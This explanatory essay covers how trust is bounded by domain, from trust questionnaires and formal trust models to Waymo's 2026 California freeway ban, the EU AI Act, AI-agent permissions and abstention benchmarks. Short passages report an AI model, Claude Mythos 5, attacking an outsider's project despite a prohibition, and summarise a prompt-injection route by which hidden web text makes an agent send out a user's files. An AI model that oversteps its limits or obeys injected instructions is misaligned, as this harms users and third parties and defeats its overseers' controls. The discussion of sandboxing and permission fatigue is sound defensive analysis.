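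Money gives people a reason to answer carefully, but the amount they stake also reflects how they feel about risk. Suppose a user will receive £10 if a program answers correctly, and would give up that chance for a guaranteed £6. If he doesn't mind risk, this implies 60% trust in the program. A cautious person might also settle for £6 while believing that the program is 75% likely to be right. Researchers can largely remove this problem by offering a lottery ticket for the same £10 instead of a fixed sum. If he finds a ticket with a 75% chance of winning as attractive as the bet on the program, his trust is about 75%, however much he dislikes risk. When the trustee is another person, as in the investment games, the money may also reflect generosity.

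These measures can rank the same trustees differently. In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), 34 people worked with a partner introduced as a robot and 33 with one introduced as a human. People rated the robot higher on the MDMT (3.87 against 3.31) and relied on it more often (28% against 22%), but gave it lower trust ratings during the task (3.30 against 3.66). A researcher who had used only one of these measures could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from a researcher who had used another. However, with groups this small, each difference could be chance, so the reversal isn't firm evidence that the measures disagree.

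### Splitting the variation in ratings

Suppose everyone on a street rates how far they would trust several neighbours with their plants, their post and a child. The ratings will vary for many reasons, only some of which concern domain-bounded trust. If each person rates each neighbour twice in all three domains, statisticians can estimate how much of the total variance in the ratings comes from each reason.

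| Source of variation | Example | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Trustor | Omar trusts everybody with everything | 20 |
| Domain | People trust their neighbours less with a child than with plants | 20 |
| Trustor and domain | Lena is strict about childcare, whoever offers | 10 |
| Trustee | The whole street thinks well of Grace | 10 |
| Trustor and trustee | Omar thinks even better of Grace than the others do | 10 |
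| Trustee and domain | The street trusts Grace especially with plants | 5 |
| All three | Lena, unlike the others, trusts Grace especially with post | 5 |
| Chance | People answer differently on different days | 20 |

The first three rows account for half of the variation but don't show whether trust in a particular neighbour stays within a domain. Lena's strictness about childcare, for example, would apply to a stranger too. The trustor's share can still be useful because it reflects propensity to trust. *The dimensionality of trust relevant constructs in four institutional domains* found that people's general disposition to trust was easy to separate from other measures of trust, while favourable attitudes toward an institution and favourable views of its trustworthiness overlapped.

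The next four rows concern opinions of particular neighbours. The trustee's share and the share for trustor and trustee together cover variation that is the same in every domain, and they add up to 20. The two shares that combine the trustee with a domain would show domain-bounded trust, and they add up to 10. In this example, then, a third of the variation in opinions of particular neighbours is tied to a domain. With the trustor's and domain's own effects removed, trust in the same neighbour in two domains would correlate at 20/30, or 0.67. The correlation would be zero if trust were strictly domain-bounded and the neighbours' records in different domains were unrelated.

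Researchers need repeated ratings to separate the chance variation of 20 from the 5 in the row above it. If everyone rated each neighbour only once in each domain, researchers would see only the combined 25. Counting all 25 as domain-specific trust would make the domain-specific share appear to be 30/50, or 60%, instead of a third.

Even a correct split doesn't show why trust in one domain correlates with trust in another. If Grace has looked after the plants, post and children well, people may trust her with all three because they have judged each record separately. Their ratings would be highly correlated even though trust in one domain hadn't affected trust in another. To test for that effect, researchers have to change what people know about one domain and measure whether their trust in another changes.

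### Comparing fields and testing transfer

Many studies that seem to be about domain-specific trust compare how much people trust different technologies in different fields. In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, Pak, Rovira and colleagues had 146 people read 16 short stories about automated devices in consumer electronics, banking, transport and health. The device worked in some stories and failed in others. After each story, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the character should trust the technology. The table gives average ratings for two of the fields, then for working and failing devices across all four.

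| | Transport | Health | Device worked | Device failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Military cadets | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Older adults | 6.3 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

The older adults distinguished most sharply between transport and health, but they trusted devices that failed about as much as devices that worked. A person's trust can therefore vary widely between domains without depending much on performance. We also can't tell what caused the differences between domains, because each story had its own device. A pacemaker differs from a blind-spot alarm in how familiar it is and in what happens if it fails.

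The published statistics allow a partial split of the variation. Within the three groups, people's disagreements about which fields deserved more trust had a variance of about 0.4, while differences in their overall level of trust had a variance of 0.2 to 0.3. These are the rows for trustor and domain together and for trustor alone, so they can't show whether trust is domain-bounded. No device appeared in two fields, so the study can't show whether people who trust a device in one field also trust it in another.

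*Trust and Responsibility in Human-AI Interaction* reports experiments that controlled for ability by comparing trust in an AI with trust in an equally capable human expert. The experiments involved 1,276 people and covered five areas of AI use. About half of the participants trusted the two equally, but this share varied considerably between areas. Ploug and colleagues, cited in Kim and colleagues' comparison of medicine and academic advising, found that the qualities people look for in an AI differ in importance between healthcare, finance and law. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 30,994 people in 35 countries and found a consistent order in the roles that people would give to AI, although overall willingness differed between countries by nearly 30 percentage points.

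These results are useful to someone deciding where to introduce AI, but they don't show whether a good experience in one field would change trust in another. Suppose Aisha and Tom rate a program before and after watching it correct spelling very well, but neither sees it give advice about medicines.

| | Spelling, before | Spelling, after | Medicines, before | Medicines, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
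| Aisha | 70 | 90 | 30 | 50 |
| Tom | 60 | 80 | 60 | 60 |

The later ratings show that Tom's trust is domain-bounded and Aisha's isn't. Her trust in the program's medical advice rose as much as her trust in its spelling, while his trust in its medical advice didn't change. The first ratings alone might suggest the opposite, because Aisha rated the two tasks differently and Tom didn't.

Researchers could measure transfer better by randomly choosing who sees the program succeed at spelling and who sees it fail. Two people's ratings before and after would not be enough, since trust might rise simply because they had become used to the program. If trust in its spelling ended at 80 in the first group and 50 in the second, and trust in its medical advice at 62 and 53, a 30-point difference in trust in the spelling would have produced a 9-point difference in trust in the medical advice. The rate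 of transfer would be 0.3, provided that the spelling results affected trust in the medical advice only by changing trust in the spelling. Soh and colleagues came close to this design when they showed people a robot that succeeded or failed at some tasks and asked how much they trusted it with others.

Mayer and Davis had a similar opportunity in the plastics factory, where managers introduced a better system for appraising workers' performance during the study. Trust in top management rose by 0.36 points on the five-point scale among workers who had gone through a new appraisal, and by 0.03 among those still waiting for one. Who went first depended on the month each worker had joined the company, so the order was close to random. Trust may have spread from appraisals to everything else the managers did. But fairer appraisals also affect pay and promotion, so workers could have become more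 willing to trust the managers with their "future in this company" without trusting them more about anything else. Separate questions about matters unrelated to appraisals, such as factory safety or the choice of machinery, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

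## Stating in advance what a person or system is trusted to do

Questionnaires record how far people's trust already extends. But some people must set the limits of trust in advance, such as a programmer whose software must decide by itself whether to rely on other software, or an official who decides which roads a driverless car may use.

### A brother who can drive but not fly

In his 1994 doctoral thesis, the computer scientist Stephen Marsh gave artificial agents formulas for deciding when to cooperate. He distinguished three kinds of trust. Basic trust is much the same as an agent's propensity to trust. General trust is how much the agent trusts another agent, with no particular task in mind. Situational trust is how much it trusts that other agent in a given situation. For example, Marsh would trust his brother to drive him to the airport, but not to fly the plane.

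He calculated situational trust by multiplying three numbers:

situational trust = utility × importance × general trust

Utility is what the agent stands to gain, from −1 to 1, and importance is how much the matter counts for it at that moment, from 0 to 1. Trust runs from −1, which is complete distrust, to just below 1. Marsh ruled out 1 itself because he thought that blind trust, which considers no evidence, isn't trust at all. The agent then works out how much trust it needs:

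cooperation threshold = perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + general trust) × importance

It cooperates if its situational trust reaches the threshold. The textbook chapter *And so, to Calculations* presents this model as two questions, how much trust you have and how much you need. With invented numbers, the brother's two jobs look like this:

| | Drive to the airport | Fly the plane |
|---|---|---|
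| General trust | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Utility | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Importance | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Perceived risk | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Perceived competence | 0.9 | 0 |
| Situational trust | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Cooperation threshold | 0.09 | 0.90 |

Marsh gets into the car but not the plane, even though his situational trust is the same for both, because competence and risk affect only the threshold that trust must reach. Mayer and colleagues also compared trust with risk, but they counted ability as a source of trust. Marsh's agents can make trust itself depend on the domain by estimating general trust only from past situations similar to the present one. An optimistic agent uses the highest trust value from those situations, a pessimist the lowest and a realist the average.

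The formulas have the odd consequence that general trust can replace competence, because they add the two together. Importance multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the agent cooperates whenever utility × general trust × (competence + general trust) is at least as large as the risk. With the numbers above, Marsh would let his brother drive at any risk up to 0.82. He would also let him fly, with no competence, at any risk up to 0.38.

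Castelfranchi and Falcone describe trust as a structure of beliefs and goals, and object to treating it as a bare quantity. Trust always concerns a task that the trustor wants done. The trustor believes that the trustee is able to do the task, that he will do it, and that circumstances will let him. They multiply the strengths of these beliefs to get a degree of trust, so a brother who can't fly a plane gets zero for flying, however willing he is. If the beliefs about his driving have strengths of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, the degree of trust in him for driving is 0.77. The trustor then decides whether to rely on him based on how much risk the trustor accepts.

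Keeping the beliefs separate also helps when the task changes. If the brother arrived on time for the airport run, that is some evidence that he would turn up for other favours, but his ability to do them and the circumstances have to be judged again.

### Trusting someone's word about a mechanic

Audun Jøsang, who studies trust in computer networks, uses "trust scope" to mean the specific kind of thing one party trusts another to do. He distinguishes functional trust, which is trust that someone can do the thing, from referral trust, which is trust that they can recommend someone who can. If Bob can't change a tyre, Alice shouldn't trust him to mend her brakes, but she may still have good reason to trust him to recommend a mechanic.

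In a chain of recommendations, every link except the last must be trust in someone's recommendations (referral trust), and the last must be trust in someone to do the task (functional trust). Every link must also have the same scope, because someone who knows good mechanics may know terrible dentists.

Jøsang's subjective logic, a method of calculating with uncertain opinions, divides each opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Suppose Alice relies on Bob's opinion of a mechanic, which is 0.9 belief, no disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty, and her belief in Bob as a judge of mechanics is 0.8. She multiplies the two beliefs to get 0.72 belief in the mechanic, and the remaining 0.28 is uncertainty. If her belief in Bob's judgement were only 0.1, she would have 0.09 belief in the mechanic, 0.91 uncertainty and still no disbelief, because a bad recommender should leave her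 knowing almost nothing about the mechanic rather than thinking badly of him.

### Licences

A professional licence works like a personal recommendation for people who don't know anyone who can give one. The public trusts the examiners to judge who is competent (referral trust), and so trusts a licensed stranger to do the work (functional trust).

Some licences set narrow limits. In the United States, a private pilot needs an extra qualification to fly the same small plane into cloud, and another to fly a large jet, so the limits cover circumstances as well as tasks. An American medical licence is broader and allows a doctor to practise in any specialty, so hospitals keep their own lists of the procedures that each surgeon may perform. Both kinds of licence set only a minimum standard, so a medical licence doesn't help a patient tell an excellent surgeon from an adequate one.

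### What an automated car's domain includes

The operational design domain of an automated car is the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to drive itself. *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), from the driverless taxi company Waymo, gives California's legal definition, which covers geographic area, type of road, range of speeds, weather, time of day and "other domain constraints".

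In California, the manufacturer of a self-driving car proposes the domain, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves or refuses it. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's new rules, requires the manufacturer to describe the domain, list the common conditions in which its cars can't drive reliably, and certify that the cars can't drive themselves outside the domain. The California Public Utilities Commission (2026), a second regulator that oversees passenger services, approved Waymo's passenger safety plan for an enlarged area in August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV had approved the area.

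Before a company can put ordinary cars into service, it must test them for at least 50,000 miles throughout the intended domain. To extend an existing permit, for example to a new type of road, it needs only 25,000 miles. In effect, the DMV accepts a record in one domain in place of half the testing in another. This is more generous when the domains are less alike, and a freeway resembles a side street far less than a second suburb resembles the first.

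Neither distance is long enough to show that serious crashes are rare. A car that averaged one every 500,000 miles would get through 50,000 miles without any about 90% of the time. Manufacturers therefore also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe.

A company with a permit needs new approval to add a type of road or an area, raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, drop a listed restriction, or change the vehicle model or hours of operation. New driving software isn't on that list, although it can change how well a car drives on every road in the domain.

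The manufacturer must also describe what a car will do if it is outside the domain. A driver may take over, in the car or remotely, or the car may bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping somewhere safe. Stopping at once can be dangerous on a freeway, so the rules mention reactions such as moving away from traffic first and continuing to a place where the car can stop under control. For cars that the public can buy or lease, the company must teach users about the domain, and before users first switch the system on, they must accept an agreement on what it can't do.

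### Off the freeways but still on city streets

Waymo's approved domain included every type of road within the mapped area, including freeways, at all speed limits, at all hours, and in all weather except widespread snow or ice on the road.

In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo told the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars had either failed to recognise the construction zones or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software on 3,871 cars and began returning them to freeways on 25 June.

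The new software didn't end the problem. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesman said that repeated incursions into zones with workers and equipment posed "an imminent hazard to public safety".

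The regulations allow the DMV to act immediately on that ground. It could have suspended the whole permit, cut the number of cars, shortened their hours or required a person on board, but it chose to remove only freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that city rides continued as usual. Waymo also stopped carrying passengers on freeways in other states, where California has no authority. The company said it did so to evaluate its performance, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

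The cars had stayed within the domain Waymo described. That description included freeways without excluding the parts under construction, so it didn't separate conditions in which the cars drove well from those in which they didn't. Excluding construction zones from the permit wouldn't have been enough on its own, because a car would still have needed to recognise one, which was part of what the cars had failed to do.

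Leaving the city permit in place was reasonable if the fault was specific to freeways. The recall report partly supports this, because in it Waymo attributes the fault to the priority the cars gave to other freeway hazards. The police incident supports it less, since police also stop traffic on city streets. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof, before it lifts the ban, that the cars can handle emergency vehicles as well as construction.

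There is also direct evidence about Waymo's driving elsewhere: the company reports an injury crash rate 82% below that of human drivers over all its driverless miles. As with the operator who had seen her second device succeed 50 times, a long direct record should outweigh a few failures in another setting. But a car drives few of its miles near people working behind cones, so an average over all its miles is weak evidence of how safe those people are.

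### Water on the road

Conditions can also change faster than anyone can amend a permit. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going.

That day, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could operate. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them off fast roads that were likely to flood. People at the company had taken over deciding where the domain ended, though the cars were no better at dealing with floods. People could do this for floods because forecasts and maps give some warning.

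The California DMV requires self-driving car companies to accept electronic messages from emergency officials that close an area. Within two minutes, the company must tell its cars to leave or avoid that area. This covers sudden closures that a permit could not have listed in advance, such as when a burst water main closes a street that was inside the domain.

### Intended purpose and general-purpose models

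The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates many AI systems by their intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use. A program that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk and must meet strict requirements, while a program that ranks recipes does not, even if the two share most of their code.

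Stating a system's purpose in advance works well for a product with one job but badly for a general-purpose model, which the Act defines partly by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. If a model is meant to help with almost anything, stating its purpose rules out very few tasks.

The Act deals with this partly by giving the makers of such models separate duties, including documenting the tasks they intend the model to perform. It can also move responsibility to whoever chooses the use, since a business that gives a general system a high-risk purpose can legally become its provider. If Helen asked a general assistant to rank the applicants for a job at her letting agency, she might take on a provider's duties with that one request, without seeing any warning on the screen.

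Developers also publish statements of intended use. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended and out-of-scope uses. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid people to use its services for tailored legal or medical advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. Such a rule affects who is to blame when an answer does harm, but it doesn't prevent the system from answering, and ChatGPT still answers questions about leases and rashes. California is much stricter with self-driving cars, requiring manufacturers to certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside their domain.

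### What an agent may do and what it does well

Permissions for AI agents are closer to the Californian approach because software can enforce them. By default, Claude Code, a programming agent Anthropic released in 2025, can read a project's files but asks before changing them or running most commands. Users can write rules that allow some actions, forbid others and make Claude Code ask before the rest. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, also released in 2025, asks for confirmation before taking consequential actions, such as buying a product.

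Such a limit depends on what mistakes and checks cost as well as on competence, so it is not a reliable rating of skill. Suppose an agent writes a good email 98 times in 100 and a good summary of the user's notes 70 times in 100. A bad email that reaches a client costs £200, a bad summary costs £1, and checking either costs 50p of the user's time. Without checks, the expected loss is £4 for each email and 30p for each summary. The user should therefore check every email and none of the summaries, even though the agent is much better at emails.

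Similarly, the freeway ban reflects the DMV's judgment that the danger to road workers was too great. It doesn't imply that the cars crash more often on freeways than human drivers do.

A written limit is also weaker than one enforced by software. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes attacked an outsider's project even under a heading that prohibited it. If the UK AI Security Institute had switched off internet access, the model could not have reached the project, whatever it believed about the maintainer.

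Even limits that software enforces can fail when a task crosses domains. In June 2025, the programmer Simon Willison warned about agents that can read private data, read text written by strangers and send information out. Each ability may be harmless by itself, but together they let a stranger hide instructions in a web page that make the agent send him the user's files. An agent asked to "sort out my deposit" may need all three abilities to read the lease, look up the landlord's website and write to the landlord. Approving each ability separately therefore doesn't show that the whole job is safe.

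Users who are asked to approve every action may get used to saying yes and stop reading the requests. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests, though perhaps nearly all of those requests were fine. Pochampally and colleagues proposed email previews but did not test whether users would keep reading them. One alternative is a sandbox, a closed environment in which the agent can freely use certain files and websites but can't reach others. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission requests by 84% in its own use. The user then makes one decision about the boundary instead of dozens about individual actions, so a mistake in setting the boundary matters more.

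### Whether models know when to stop

Permissions control an assistant's actions, but they don't prevent it from giving wrong legal advice, which only requires producing text. No outsider can list in advance every question the assistant would get wrong, so the assistant itself has to recognise such questions and say so. This ability is what makes Priya's yes more reliable than Mark's.

Polina Kirichenko and colleagues tested part of this ability with *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of questions that a model should sometimes decline to answer. Some leave out a necessary fact, some rest on a false premise, and some have answers that nobody knows. A second model judged the replies and counted the first as abstaining if it said "I don't know", expressed great uncertainty or pointed out what was wrong with the question. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Training models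 to reason step by step, which makes them better at mathematics, made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, even on questions in mathematics and science.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models may recognize internally that a problem can't be solved but still fail to abstain. As with the car that detected the flood and drove on, better detection would not be enough, because the system also has to act on what it detects.

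*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that a search tool generally helped models with questions that had answers, but made them less likely to abstain from questions that had none. A search nearly always returns something, and a model may treat a page about a similar subject as evidence for an answer.

A question can fall outside a person's domain because nobody can answer it, or because someone else is better qualified to. A surgeon who is asked which shares will do well next year should decline because nobody knows. The question of how a company's pension liabilities affect its value has a good answer, but a surgeon isn't the person to give it. *AbstentionBench* divides questions into answerable and unanswerable, so a model could do well on it and still fail to identify which answerable questions are beyond its ability.

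OpenAI published figures in September 2025 that bear more directly on this. Two of its small models answered factual questions that all had answers:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The two models answered about the same number of questions correctly, but the newer one was right 46% of the time when it gave an answer, compared with 24% for the older one. The older model had higher accuracy across all questions, but it would be the better choice for a user only if a wrong answer did less than about 1/25 as much harm as a right answer did good. OpenAI's researchers argued that most benchmarks encourage guessing because they give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer.

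Both models date from 2025, and the newer one was still wrong more often than right when it answered instead of abstaining. But the comparison shows that developers can make a model better at recognizing its limits without making it more knowledgeable.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model that learned in training to give "I don't know" as its final answer. Its evaluation used 8,220 questions from *AbstentionBench*, of which 3,678 were unanswerable. A model that declined every question would fail on the other 55%. Including answerable questions matters because a developer could otherwise make a model look modest by training it to decline everything.

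### What narrow limits cost

Suppose Helen's assistant correctly answers 95% of questions about ordinary leases and 60% of questions about unusual ones, and she asks 40 questions about unusual leases in a typical month. If she stops using it for unusual leases, she avoids 16 wrong answers a month but loses 24 right ones. Stopping is worth it only if a wrong answer does more than one and a half times as much harm as a right one does good, which may well be true for leases.

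Her choice also depends on what she would do instead. A solicitor would probably do better than the assistant. But if she would otherwise guess, and be right half the time, she would get 20 answers about unusual leases wrong instead of 16. A limit that looks cautious can cause more mistakes if people turn to something worse.

Waymo's passengers face a similar choice. Some will take a slower robotaxi through city streets, and others will take the freeway with a human driver. If the 82% reduction in injury crashes held on freeways, human drivers would have five or six injury crashes on those trips for every one that robotaxis would have had. But the figure covers all types of road, so the difference on freeways could be much smaller. It also doesn't measure how bad a rare event could be. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit on Highway 101, but a car at speed among people on foot could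 kill several.

The DMV could in principle have imposed a narrower restriction, barring the cars only from stretches with roadworks and leaving them the rest of the freeway network. Waymo had already tried something like this. After the incidents in the spring, it updated its software and changed its operations to identify planned construction zones and keep cars out of them, yet cars drove into another closure in November. The DMV could be sure that a car was off the freeway, but not that it would recognise a row of cones. If nobody can reliably detect where a narrower restriction applies, a broader one may be the only kind that works.

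How long a restriction lasts depends on whether the trustee can still gather evidence of improvement. A company with no access to freeways could never show that its cars had improved there. Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The California DMV must lift a restriction once it concludes from the company's data that the fault has been corrected.
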